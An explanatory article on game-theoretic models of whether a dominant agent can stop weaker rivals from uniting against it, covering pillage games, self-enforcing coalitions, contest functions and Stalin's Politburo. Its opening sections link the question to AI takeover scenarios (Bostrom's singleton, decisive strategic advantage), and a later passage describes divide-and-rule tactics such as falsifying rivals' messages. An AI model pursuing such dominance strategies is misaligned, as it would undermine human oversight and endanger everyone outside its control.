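# Can a dominant agent stop its rivals from forming a coalition against it?

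## What is a dominant agent, and what would it have to prevent?

A dominant agent is the strongest single agent in a contest for control, such as the most powerful state in a region or the largest faction in a ruling party. It can still lose if weaker agents combine against it. Economists and political scientists study such contests with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) consider such contests too, asking whether one AI system, or the company or state behind it, could come to control everything.

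If three agents have 45, 30 and 25 units of power, the first is the strongest, but the other two have 55 units between them and can beat it. Suppose six units then move from the weaker agents to the strongest, so that the three hold 51, 27 and 22. The two weaker agents now have only 49 units between them, and no coalition can beat the first agent by strength alone. The first agent is now predominant, which means it has more power than all the others combined. Predominance depends on an agent's share of the total. If the first agent had grown to 51 while its rivals kept their 55, they could still beat it.

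A predominant agent has little to fear from a coalition, at least where the stronger side always wins. An agent with 45 units out of 100 is in much more danger, because its rivals hold 55 between them. The question is whether it can stop them from combining, or from staying combined, until it has beaten or outgrown them.

### Power, coalitions and agreements

Power means an agent's ability to win a conflict, expressed as a number. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1989) gives each state a stock of some divisible resource, which the state tries to increase and which also measures its ability to overcome adversaries. Most models treat a coalition's power as the sum of its members' power. This overstates the power of real coalitions, because allies lose some of their strength to poor coordination.

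A coalition is a set of agents that use their power jointly. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, describes its members as choosing and carrying out a joint course of action, while separate coalitions act independently of one another. A winning coalition is strong enough to impose its will on everyone outside it, which means its share of total power exceeds the winning threshold, α. Under majority rule α is one half, so any two of the agents with 45, 30 and 25 units form a winning coalition. Raising α to 0.6 protects the strongest agent, because the two weaker agents have only 55 percent between them and nobody can win without the strongest. But it also limits the strongest agent, which could not win alone even with 51 percent, a share that would be enough under majority rule.

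Much depends on whether coalition members can rely on one another. A binding agreement is one that the parties cannot later break. Ray writes that the law, social sanctions, or the prospect of retaliation in later dealings might make an agreement binding. In a contest for control of everything, there may be no court above the contestants. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) studies societies whose institutions do not allow political commitments. A ruling coalition there has to be strong enough to beat any challenger. It also has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup able to expel the rest would gain by doing so.

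A weaker agent can join others against the dominant agent, which political scientists call balancing, or side with the dominant agent, which they call bandwagoning. A bandwagoner may share in a quick victory, but it may then be left alone with a stronger partner. If the dominant agent wins completely, it controls everything, an outcome called hegemony.

### The AI writers' terms

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Possible examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten, and a moral code that everyone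 found it in their interest to follow and enforce. Hegemony is a narrower idea that covers only the singletons in which one contestant has beaten or absorbed the rest.

Bostrom thought a singleton could plausibly result if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, since it could use the lead to stop others from catching up. He later called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) quotes the definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". An agent need not be predominant to have such an advantage. If it can reliably stop its rivals from forming a coalition, 45 units out of 100 may be enough.

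People disagree about how large a technological lead an agent would need to be dominant. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the race to build artificial general intelligence, accepts that very advanced AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over competitors with only 2025 AI, but argues that the same system may not give one over competitors who are slightly behind. The paper also doubts that anyone could keep a large lead, partly because AI companies' defences against hacking stood at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, well below the level needed to keep out a determined and well-resourced state.

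### Which outcomes can last

Game theorists have two standard ways to judge whether an outcome of such a contest is secure, and both use the idea of blocking, which Ray and Vohra (2013) explain in their survey *Coalition Formation*. A coalition blocks an outcome if it can replace that outcome with one that all its members prefer. One of the two ways is to ask whether the outcome is in the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can block.

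Suppose the agents with 45, 30 and 25 units of power compete for a prize of 100, which any majority of power can divide as it likes. Any two agents form a majority, so a pair that receives less than 100 between them can take the whole prize and split the gain. A division is safe only if each of the three pairs already receives the full 100, which would make the pairs' totals add up to 300. But each agent belongs to two pairs, so adding the totals counts every share twice and gives only 200. Some pair can therefore do better under any division, which means the core is empty.

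The stable set, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944, is a weaker test that applies to a whole set of outcomes at once. No outcome in the set may block another, and each outcome outside the set must be blocked by one inside it. In the three-agent game, one stable set consists of the three even splits between two agents: 50–50–0, 50–0–50 and 0–50–50. Moving from one of these to another benefits only one agent, who is not a majority. Any other division leaves at least two agents with less than 50 each, and those two can move to an even split between themselves.

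The strongest agent gains nothing from its extra power in these outcomes. Like the agent with 25 units, it receives either 50 or zero, because any two agents make a majority. If the agents instead have 51, 27 and 22 units, the first can take the whole prize alone, and it will block any division that gives it less. The core then contains only the outcome in which the first agent has everything, which is also the only outcome in the stable set.

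Power stays fixed in this game while the agents fight over something else, but in a contest for control the prize may itself be a source of power. *Pillage and property* (2006) models that case. Any coalition can seize the holdings of a less powerful one, and it always succeeds and loses nothing in doing so. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth, so each seizure changes who can seize next. The paper interprets the game's stable set as a balance of power that arises from the contest.

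Both tests are limited by their assumption that agents look only one step ahead. Ray and Vohra illustrate this with two players who start with a payoff of 1 each. The first player can move both of them to a payoff of zero, and from there the second player can move both to 10. The starting point belongs to the core and to the stable set because the first player's own step is a loss, but a first player who looked ahead would accept that loss to reach 10. An agent considering whether to help the strongest agent against a third party faces a similar problem, since the spoils of the first victory may be a poor guide to its position afterwards.

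### When the stronger side can lose

In the three-agent game a majority always gets its way. Real conflicts are less predictable, and economists represent the uncertainty with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' power into each side's probability of winning. The most common one, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) report in *Contest Functions*, is the ratio form that the economist Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying and similar competitions:

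p = a^m / (a^m + d^m)

In this formula, a is the attacker's power, d is the defender's, and p is the attacker's probability of winning. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, named after the "decisiveness parameter" in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995). Sides with equal power have equal chances whatever the value of m. With 60 units against 40, the stronger side wins with probability 0.55 when m is 0.5, 0.60 when m is 1, and 0.69 when m is 2. As m approaches zero, each side's chance of winning approaches one half, regardless of power. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance approaches certainty. The standard Lanchester equations of military combat assume that the stronger side is certain to win, as Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*.

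The value of predominance depends on how decisive the contest is, which m measures. An agent with 51 units against a united 49 wins with probability 0.52 when m is 2, and with only 0.60 when m is 10. Holding just over half the units guarantees a win if the contest is fully decisive, but adds little to the chance of winning if it is noisy.

It also changes how much a coalition helps its members. With more than two sides, Tullock's formula makes each side's chance of winning its own power raised to m, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all sides. The table applies this to the agent with 45 units, whose rivals have 30 and 25. In one case the rivals fight it and each other separately, and in the other they pool their power into a single force of 55.

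| Decisiveness (m) | Dominant agent's chance, rivals separate | Dominant agent's chance, rivals united |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

When m is 1, the dominant agent gains nothing by keeping its rivals apart. When m is lower, it does slightly better against a united force than against separate rivals. Rivals gain from combining only when m is above 1. If m is 2, for example, a united force of 55 counts as 55 squared, or 3,025, while separate forces of 30 and 25 count as 30 squared plus 25 squared, or 1,525. In a highly decisive contest, where m is large, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the rivals combine.

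Hirshleifer criticized the ratio form because it implies that a side which commits no resources loses everything to an opponent who commits any, so giving up without a fight is never worthwhile. He proposed a formula based on the difference between the two sides' forces, and argued that it suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Under this formula, submission can be rational. In one example, a contestant who values the prize at 400 commits about 66 units of effort, and an opponent who values it at 100 commits none and still keeps about 7 percent. This matters for a dominant agent because rivals who expect to keep something after submitting have less reason to join a coalition.

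### Two ways for a coalition to fail

A coalition against the strongest agent can fail because it never forms, or because it forms and then breaks up. Ray and Vohra make the same distinction using the example of firms that plan a cartel. While they negotiate, each firm may prefer to stay out, but it first has to predict whether the remaining firms will form a smaller cartel without it. Once the cartel exists, each member may be tempted to cheat. The first problem is formation and the second is enforcement, and solving one does not solve the other. For example, rivals who could trust each other completely might still never agree on who should bear the burden of the fight.

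A dominant agent may have three advantages that help it cause either failure. One is a larger stockpile of resources. If the agent with 45 units adds more than ten while its rivals gain none, it passes their combined 55 and becomes predominant, although its rivals may anticipate this and unite earlier. The dominant agent can also spend its stockpile on bribes.

Speed can also help a dominant agent. If an agent with 45 units attacks the rival with 30 before the rival with 25 can join in, it wins with probability 0.69 when m is 2. Against both rivals together, its probability of winning would be 0.40.

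The last is better communication. Rivals have to find out that they face a common threat, agree on a response and act at about the same time. An agent that can read, block or falsify their messages can interfere with each of these steps. It can also divide and rule by treating its opponents differently to keep them apart, for instance by promising one safety while preparing to attack another.

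## Is the wish to survive enough to unite weaker agents against the strongest?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the wish to survive was enough. He argued in 1979 that states care above all about survival, and that balances of power tend to form among them whether or not any state wants one. Many scholars have since disputed this, including some who share his general outlook, as Özgüler (2013) recounts in *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics*.

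Game theorists have examined this question in a very simple model, where resources are power, the stronger side always wins, and the winners can take the losers' resources and divide them. Weaker agents in this model have a good reason to stop anyone from gaining more than half of all resources, since whoever helps another agent do so is helping to destroy themselves. They have much less reason to stop the strongest agent before it reaches half.

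### Threats and counterthreats

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) assume that national leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. Before leaders join an alliance or start a war, they consider what position it would leave them in.

A threat in this model is a proposal to divide the resources differently, backed by a winning coalition whose members would all gain. A threatened agent can answer with a counterthreat, a rival proposal backed by a different winning coalition. To form that coalition, the threatened agent usually has to win over some of the agents behind the threat. A counterthreat is viable only if it would survive further bargaining, so the agent making it has to consider what the others could offer next.

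Suppose five agents, A to E, hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units. A coalition needs more than 150 of the 300 units to win. A, B, C and D threaten to eliminate E and take ten units each. E can respond by offering A some of its own units. If E offers 15, A gets more than the ten it would gain by joining the attack, but B, C and D can then offer A 20 of E's units, and the bidding continues. E can survive by offering 30, which leaves it with ten units and brings A to 150, exactly half the total. The others won't offer A more, because with 151 units A could eliminate them all.

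Whether an agent can save itself in this way depends on whether it is essential, meaning that it belongs to some minimal winning coalition. A winning coalition is minimal if it would stop winning if it lost any one member. E is essential because A and E together have 160 units, while neither has enough to win alone.

Suppose four agents hold 100, 100, 90 and 10 units. Any two of the three larger agents can win together, and adding the smallest agent never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Even if it gave away all its units, it could raise another agent to at most 110. The three larger agents can therefore divide its ten units among themselves, and none of them has a reason to object.

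An agent's size matters less here than its position. Ten units are useless in that case, but they would be enough for an agent to survive between two others with 145 units each, because either would need only a little help to win.

| Division of 300 units | Essential agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 50, 50, 40, 40 | All | Everyone survives, but a threatened agent may have to give up resources |
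| 100, 100, 90, 10 | The three largest | The others can eliminate the smallest |
| 145, 145, 10 | All | The smallest can survive by ceding five units |
| 150, 50, 50, 40, 10 | All | Nobody has to give up anything |
| 160, 50, 50, 40 | Only the largest | The largest can take everything |

Niou and Ordeshook distinguish between the agents' survival and the safety of their resources. They prove that every agent's survival is secure if and only if all agents are essential, and that the division of resources is stable if and only if one agent holds exactly half.

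The second result makes a very powerful agent a condition of peace. If A has 150 units, the other four also have 150 between them and cannot beat it. Every winning coalition has to include A, and A gains nothing by joining one, because its partners will not let it hold more than half the units. If no agent has exactly half and none is predominant, some coalition can always make a threat that makes some agent lose something.

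Under these theorems, the weaker agents' wish to survive prevents hegemony, but it can also help a dominant agent grow. E can bring A to half of all resources with a gift of 30 units, whereas B or C would need 100, far more than E has. A threatened agent will therefore often give up the least by transferring resources to the strongest, and A can go from 120 units to 150 without a fight. A then needs only one more unit to become predominant, and if resources can grow, it may gain that unit without another transfer.

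### Pillage games

The economist J. S. Jordan called the contests in *Pillage and property* pillage games, and allowed for several ways in which wealth and numbers might combine to produce power in them. A power function, written π(C, x), gives the power of coalition C when the agents' wealth is divided according to x. It must meet three conditions, which Rowat and Kerber (2014) explain in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*:

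- Gaining members never weakens a coalition. If C′ contains C, then π(C′, x) ≥ π(C, x).
- A coalition never becomes weaker if none of its members loses wealth. If each member has at least as much under y as under x, then π(C, y) ≥ π(C, x).
- A coalition becomes stronger if all its members gain wealth. If each member has more under y than under x, then π(C, y) > π(C, x).

Agents can move from division x to division y if those who gain from the change are more powerful than those who lose. Each side's power depends on the wealth its members hold before the move. Agents whose wealth stays the same count toward neither side.

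Jung (2008) proves in *Spatial Pillage Game* that when wealth is the only source of power, the core contains only divisions in which one agent owns everything or two agents own half each. In any other division, some agent can lose its wealth, because all the others acting together can take the wealth of an agent with less than half, and an agent with more than half can take the rest.

The stable set is larger and consists of all divisions in which each agent owns everything, nothing, or a share of one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on. With three agents and 100 units, this adds the division 50–25–25 and its rearrangements, in which all three survive.

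The 50–25–25 division depends on foresight. The agent with 50 units could rob one of its rivals, since 50 is more than 25, and the other rival would lose nothing at first. But the robber would then have 75 units and could take the remaining 25. If the second rival expects this, it will help defend the first, and their combined 50 units are enough to hold off the attacker. Jordan showed that every stable set in a pillage game corresponds to some shared expectation about what will happen next.

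A dominant agent does not always do well in this game. If three agents start with 45, 30 and 25 units, a single move can take them to any one of four divisions in the stable set. The strongest agent has 50 units in three of these (50–25–25, 50–50–0 and 50–0–50). In the fourth, 0–50–50, the other two have combined and taken everything it had.

The result also differs from Niou and Ordeshook's model, in which any division is stable if one agent has exactly half. If three agents hold 50, 30 and 20 units, for example, nobody in their model can make a successful threat, because a threat requires a majority of all resources. In the pillage game, the agent with 30 units can rob the agent with 20, and the strongest agent doesn't need to intervene because it can still defend its own half.

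### Bystanders who do not help

When wealth is split 50–25–25, the weaker agents survive only if the one not under attack is willing to help defend the other. Dutta and Vohra (2016), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, study pillage games in which an agent can rob another while the rest stand by. In their version, agents look ahead, share the same expectations and choose their best available moves, but an agent with half the wealth can still take the holdings of the weakest. That makes it predominant, and it can then eliminate the others.

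Under the stricter of the two tests for rational moves, there is a stable set that contains only equal divisions among one, two, four or eight agents, and so on in powers of two. An agent can therefore remain dominant only by controlling everything. With three agents, the set no longer includes 50–25–25, which leaves only sole ownership and equal splits between two agents.

The less strict test allows other patterns of expectations, and in one of them the strongest agent robs a weakest one from every unequal starting point until it owns everything. If the agents start with 45, 30 and 25 units, the strongest first takes the 25 and then uses its 70 units to take the remaining 30. The agent with 30 could have prevented this by helping the agent with 25, but after the first robbery it is too weak to resist.

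Four equal agents can also end up as two under this test. The first two agents rob the fourth, which gives them 37.5 units each, and then rob the third, which gives them 50 each. They have to share the gains equally both times. If one of them came out ahead after the first robbery, it could take everything for itself, so the other would not have joined in.

Distance may also prevent agents from helping each other. In Jung's version, agents can combine their power only if they gather in the same region. With three agents, one stable set then also includes cases where one agent has more than half of the wealth and its two rivals have equal shares in separate regions. Jung considers these cases implausible because the strongest agent could rob its rivals one after the other. When agents can foresee how the contest will end, location doesn't affect which divisions of wealth last, since those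 who expect to lose can gather beforehand.

### Agents with strength of their own

Agents in most pillage games differ only in their wealth. Real contestants also differ in skill, position or technology, which an attacker may be unable to take from them. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, give each agent a fixed strength in addition to its wealth:

π(C, x) = sum over the members of C of (xᵢ + vᵢ)

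An agent's power is its wealth, xᵢ, plus its own strength, vᵢ. An agent that owns all the wealth is secure if its power at least equals the combined strength of the others. Suppose the total wealth is 100 and three agents each have a strength of 80. An agent that owns everything has a power of 180 and the other two together have 160, so the owner is secure. If each agent's strength is 120, the owner has 220 and the other two together have 240, so they can take its wealth.

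A third agent with even a little strength can upset a balance between two others. If two agents have equal power and share all the wealth, a third agent with no wealth and a strength of one can side with either and decide the contest. Kerber and colleagues prove that such a balance belongs to the core only if agents without wealth also have no strength.

They also find that many three-agent games have no stable set, and that stable sets in which all three agents keep some wealth occur only in special cases. The 50–25–25 balance may therefore be a poor guide to contests between unlike rivals.

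A group's size can also matter more than its wealth. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia) studies the case where the larger group always wins, and wealth decides only between groups of equal size. With three agents, the only stable set consists of the three allocations in which two agents each hold half the wealth and the third has nothing. A dominant agent in this game cannot make itself safe by growing richer, because two agents with nothing can still rob a third that owns everything.

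When one agent is much stronger than the others, their survival can depend on a very particular division of wealth. In an example from Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015), *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, an agent with a strength of ten faces three weaker ones. It can overpower all three together except at four special divisions, where their combined strength rises to equal its own. The core contains only the division in which the strong agent owns everything. But the game has two stable sets, and each also includes two of the special divisions, where the strong agent has nothing. The example was built to prove a mathematical point, but it shows that a stable set can include divisions in which weaker agents resist an agent that would normally beat them all.

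### Why other models disagree

In the models so far, agents can settle a new division as soon as a strong enough coalition supports it. *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) instead uses an extensive-form game, which specifies when each player moves and what each player knows at that point, and no player can enforce an agreement. Wagner finds that systems of two to five states can all be stable, and that three is the most stable number in one well-defined sense.

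If two states attack a third, the victim can direct its forces against one attacker and leave the other unopposed. The unopposed attacker then absorbs the victim's resources and may soon approach half of all resources. The other attacker has to stop it, so the victim gains an ally before it has lost everything. How much the victim keeps depends on how quickly an unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long states need to redirect their forces. Wagner suggests that the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example of allies who could not trust each other with the spoils.

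The attackers' conflicting interests help the victim here, because the total is fixed and one attacker's gain endangers the other. Binding agreements may make things worse for the victim, since two attackers who could commit to a fair division would have less reason to fight each other. For this reason Wagner rejects the political scientist William Riker's earlier theory of balance-of-power games, which implicitly assumed that coalition members could enforce their agreements.

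Niou, among others, pointed out to Wagner that the victim could do better by giving the unopposed attacker just enough to reach one half. This is how E survives in the five-agent example. Wagner replied that this works only if the other attacker cannot respond before the transfer is complete. If the other attacker can make a counter-offer, it and the victim will both prefer to join forces against the unopposed attacker. So whether the strongest agent can rise peacefully to one half depends partly on how quickly the transfer is completed.

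Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, later built their own extensive-form model, also without an outside power to enforce agreements. They found conditions under which all states keep their sovereignty, but they claim only that anarchy yields stability in at least one abstract world.

Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) gives Waltz less support. Özgüler reports that Powell found "no general tendency to balance" in a model with three states. A state that sees another under attack can help the victim, join the attacker or stay out. Fighting brings losses and its outcome is uncertain, and the survivors still have to deal with each other afterwards. A state may therefore lose more than it gains by helping the victim, even if the attacker would be dangerous after a victory.

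Niou and Ordeshook's agents face none of these difficulties. They know which side would win, and an agent that lets another gain more than half of the resources is certain to be at its mercy. The theorems also concern survival, which does not require the weaker agents to form an alliance. E survives by giving resources to the strongest agent, which is closer to appeasement than to balancing. The models therefore differ less in how weak agents behave than in whether that behaviour keeps them safe.

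In Özgüler's own model, there is a third possibility, that states balance without forming a coalition. Each state divides its forces among its rivals in peacetime to maximize its security. If no state is predominant, they can reach an equilibrium in which every pair of states points equal forces at each other. With 45, 30 and 25 units, the strongest state directs 25 units at the second and 20 at the third, and each directs the same number back. Each of the weaker states directs its remaining five units at the other. If the strongest had 51 units and the others had 27 and 22, the two weaker states could not match it even with all their forces.

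### How much depends on the assumptions

Weaker agents can stop the strongest at half of the total only if they know how much it holds. Suppose that in the five-agent example, A has secretly built up ten extra units, so it holds 130 of a total of 310. E still offers A 30 units, expecting this to bring A to exactly half. A then has 160 units against 150 for all the others together, so E's attempt to survive has made A predominant.

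Such mistakes are easy to make when power is hard to measure. Özgüler notes that an estimate of a country's strength must account for its technology and the location and mobility of its forces, among many other things. A fighter aircraft based in central Anatolia can reach the border of any of Turkey's neighbours in less than two hours, so it is unclear how much it should count toward Turkey's strength on each front.

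The models' assumption that resources pass intact to the winner is also most plausible when everyone knows who is stronger. Rowat and Kerber give the example of merchant ships that surrender to pirates without a fight. If either side misjudged the other's strength, they might fight, and both could lose resources.

Whether agents can transfer power to one another also matters. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a case in which Google sold patents to the phone maker HTC, which used them days later to bring its own case against Apple. But resources may be worth more to one owner than to another. If E's 30 units became 35 in A's hands, A would have 155 units against the others' 150. If they became 25, A would have 145, and the other agents could still outbid E.

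*Power and efficiency in production pillage games* examines a related problem, in which redistributing land may increase total production but deprive the original owners of the power they need to insist on compensation. The owners would then block the change, even though everyone could in principle gain from it. A weak agent that gives up resources to survive takes a similar risk, since it will have less power if the strongest agent later tries to take more.

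One half is so important because an agent that passes it is assumed to be certain of victory. Under Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 2, A's chance of winning barely changes as it passes one half, and even with its original 120 units A would have a 0.31 chance against all the others together. The weaker agents are then in some danger well before A reaches one half. They may still want to stop A, but they no longer have an obvious point at which they must all act.

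## Why might a coalition against the strongest agent break up?

Even if the weaker agents all want to stop the strongest, each has to consider what its partners will do after they win. Take the agents with 45, 30 and 25 units again, in a contest that the stronger side always wins. The agents with 30 and 25 can remove the strongest, but the agent with 30 can then remove the agent with 25 too. It may promise not to, but nobody can hold it to that promise once the strongest agent is gone. The agent with 25 foresees this and refuses to join.

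Economists call this a commitment problem. Both partners might gain from an agreement, but one of them would later have a reason to break it. This problem protects the strongest agent, even though its two rivals have more power combined. It also keeps the strongest agent from taking over, because that agent would need one rival's help to remove the other, and would then turn on the rival that helped.

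### A game without promises

Acemoglu and colleagues built a general theory of ruling coalitions on this reasoning. In their game, each agent i has a fixed amount of power, γᵢ, and γ(X) stands for the combined power of a coalition X. Everyone belongs to the ruling coalition at the start, and the game then goes through the following steps:

1. Chance picks a member, who proposes a coalition that includes itself. This may be a smaller coalition or the present one.
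2. The members of the proposed coalition vote in turn. The proposal passes if those in favour have more than a share α of the present ruling coalition's power.
3. If a smaller coalition wins the vote, everyone outside it loses all power for good, and the remaining members return to the first step.
4. If the proposal fails, another member makes one. The game ends when the members vote to keep the present coalition or when everyone's proposal has failed.

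The winning threshold is always a share of the units held by the agents still in the game. Under majority rule, an agent with 30 units out of 100 cannot win alone, but it can once the only other agent left has 25.

The final coalition divides the spoils by a rule that its members cannot change in advance. In the simplest case they share in proportion to power, so an agent with four units of power gets a third of the spoils in a coalition with 12 units, and 40 percent in a coalition with ten. Every agent wants to be in the ruling coalition and wants the rest of that coalition to be as weak as possible. Each round of expulsions also very slightly reduces the payoff of the agents involved.

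Acemoglu and colleagues also approach the problem without specifying who proposes or votes. They look for a rule, φ, that picks a ruling coalition from any group X and meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Inclusion: φ always picks some coalition, and all its members come from X.
- Power: the coalition has more than a share α of X's power.
- Self-enforcement: if the coalition were the whole group, φ would pick it again.
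- Rationality: if two coalitions within X are both winning and self-enforcing, φ does not pick the more powerful one.

The last condition makes sense because any two winning coalitions share at least one member, and the shared members get more in the weaker coalition.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. It starts with single agents, who are always self-enforcing because they have nobody left to expel, and works up to larger groups. For each group X, it lists the smaller coalitions that are self-enforcing and strong enough to win within X. If there are none, X itself is self-enforcing. If there are some, the one with the least power becomes the ruling coalition:

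φ(X) = the least powerful coalition among X itself and every Z inside X with γ(Z) > α·γ(X) and φ(Z) = Z

The rule picks a single coalition unless two coalitions have exactly equal power. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, without such ties, rational players of the voting game always end up with the coalition the rule picks, after at most one round of expulsions. A second round never happens because the players it would expel would have voted against the first.

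### Which coalitions last

Under majority rule, a pair is self-enforcing only if its members have exactly equal power, since otherwise the stronger can expel the weaker. A trio is self-enforcing if no member has more power than the other two together. Any two members could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join in.

Larger groups can fail for the same reason, since a trio that would last on its own is a danger to everyone outside it. Suppose four agents have 3, 4, 5 and 10 units, so a coalition needs more than 11 of the 22 units to win. The strongest agent cannot win alone, and it cannot find partners because it is stronger than any two rivals combined and would rule alone once the third had gone. Its three rivals have 12 units, and none of them could dominate the other two. They expel the strongest agent and take 25, 33 and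 42 percent of the spoils.

The strongest agent does better if the four have 2, 4, 7 and 10 units. The three weaker agents could again outvote it, with 13 units out of 23, but the agent with 7 would then be stronger than the other two combined, so the agents with 2 and 4 do not want to join. Instead, the agents with 4, 7 and 10 form a trio that would last, and they expel the agent with 2.

If five agents have 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 units, none of them loses power. The four weaker agents have 22 units against the strongest agent's 20, but they can win only if all of them take part. The agent with 10 refuses to join, because the other three would expel it next, as they do in the first of these examples. No one will help the strongest agent expel a rival either, because without even the weakest agent, the others would have only 19 units against its 20.

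An agent's share of total power is therefore a poor guide to its safety. The agent with ten of the 22 units has about 45 percent of the total, as does the strongest agent in the opening example, but the first loses everything while the second keeps its place. The outcome depends on how the remaining power is divided among the rivals.

*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) illustrates the theory with agents who have 20, 11, 7 and 3 units. The three weaker agents could together expel the strongest, with 21 units against 20, but the agent with 11 could later expel the other two, so all four stay. If one unit moved from the agent with 11 to the agent with 7, the three would have 10, 8 and 3 units. None of them could then dominate the other two, so the three would expel the strongest agent. A dominant agent may therefore be safer if one of its rivals is much stronger than the others.

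### When more power is dangerous

The theory also implies that an agent can lose by becoming stronger. The table shows how the outcome depends on the power of a fourth agent that joins three others with 3, 4 and 5 units of power. It assumes majority rule and spoils shared in proportion to power.

| Fourth agent's power | Ruling coalition | Fourth agent's share of the spoils |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
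| 4.5 | 3, 4, 4.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| 13 | 13 | 100% |

If the fourth agent has 4.5 units, it is a better partner for the agents with 3 and 4 units than the agent with 5 is, because it will claim less of what they win. These three then expel the agent with 5, the strongest of the four. If the fourth agent has 10 units, the others can't trust it because it is too strong, but it still can't beat them. If it has 13, it holds more than half of the total of 25 and doesn't need the others to trust it.

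Ignoring exact ties, the fourth agent belongs to the ruling coalition if it has between 1 and 5 units. Between 5 and 12 it gets nothing, and above 12 it rules alone. An agent that grew slowly would have to pass through the range in which it gets nothing before it could rule alone. Power is fixed in this model, so we cannot infer from it whether the others would act earlier if they saw the agent growing.

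The strongest agent can also lose its place in the ruling coalition by growing stronger. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, four agents have 2, 10, 15 and 20 units of power. If a fifth has 21, it rules together with the agents with 2 and 20. If it has 40, the agents with 10, 15 and 20 expel it and the agent with 2. Growing from 21 to 40 units raises its share of total power from 31 to 46 percent but reduces its share of the spoils from 49 percent to zero.

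A more general result applies when the strongest agent is just short of predominance, meaning that it has less power than all its rivals combined but more than all of them except the weakest combined. It would become predominant if any rival disappeared, so it could overpower its partners in any smaller coalition that included it. Either the whole group stays together or the strongest agent loses its place. A group of agents with power 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 stays together, while in a group with power 3, 4, 5 and 10 the strongest agent loses its place.

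### Why groups of seven may last and groups of six may not

If the agents are so close in strength that a larger coalition always has more power than a smaller one, then under majority rule a ruling coalition can only have 2ᵏ − 1 members (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on).

A group of four or five cannot last because it contains a self-enforcing trio with a majority. In a group of six, the three strongest members can expel the other three. In a group of seven, three agents are a minority, and any majority of four, five or six would itself break up, so all seven members stay. In a group of ten, the seven weakest expel the three strongest, because an agent's share is largest when its partners are weak.

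Adding or removing a member also makes a self-enforcing coalition unstable. Under majority rule, two separate self-enforcing coalitions can never merge into a larger one that lasts, because the stronger could expel the weaker. A single agent counts as a self-enforcing coalition, so adding even a very weak member makes the coalition unstable, and the old members may then expel the newcomer. The consequences of removing a member can be much worse. In the five-agent example, the agent with 20 units would take over if the agent with 3 died. Small changes in the members' power don't change the outcome.

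### The effect of a higher winning threshold

Raising α can shrink the ruling coalition, even though it means that expelling anyone takes more power. Partners also find it harder to expel each other later, so the members of a small coalition that could not last under majority rule may be able to trust each other. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), an earlier version of the theory, shows this with agents that have 3, 4 and 5 units. The following table applies the paper's rule to the same agents at several thresholds.

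| Winning threshold (α) | Ruling coalition |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 0.56 | 4, 5 |
| 0.575 | 3, 4 |
| 0.60 | 4, 5 |
| 0.65 | 3, 5 |
| 0.70 | 4, 5 |
| 0.80 | 3, 4, 5 |

When α is 0.575, expelling an agent takes 57.5 percent of the group's power. The agents with 3 and 4 together have 58.3 percent, just enough to expel the strongest. Once only those two remain, the agent with 4 has 57.1 percent of their combined power, just too little to expel the other. The two weaker agents can therefore act together without fear of each other, and the strongest loses the protection it had under majority rule. When α is 0.80, no pair has enough power to expel the third agent, so all three are safe again.

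A dominant agent may therefore not be safer in a contest where attackers need a clear advantage. The higher threshold makes the dominant agent harder to attack, but it can also make its rivals less afraid of each other, so the agent's safety depends on which effect is stronger.

### Stalin's Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their theory with the Politburo, the highest ruling body of the Soviet Union. Its members held all the top government positions and in practice decided one another's fates. Of the 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952, 12 were still alive in 1952. Seventeen of the 28 deaths were executions ordered by the Politburo. Petrovsky was the only member in those 33 years who left the Politburo and survived.

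The theory offers an explanation for why killings came in waves. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the Politburo to the group with 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 units, in which everyone is safe until one member dies. They point to three episodes:

- Two members, Tomsky and Ordzhonikidze, killed themselves, and in less than a year the regime executed 11 current or former members. Some members executed in 1939 had voted two years earlier for the execution of their colleagues Bukharin and Rykov.
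- Nobody in the Politburo had been executed for nine years when Andrei Zhdanov died of a heart attack in 1948. Lavrentiy Beria and Georgy Malenkov then had Zhdanov's associates in the government executed.
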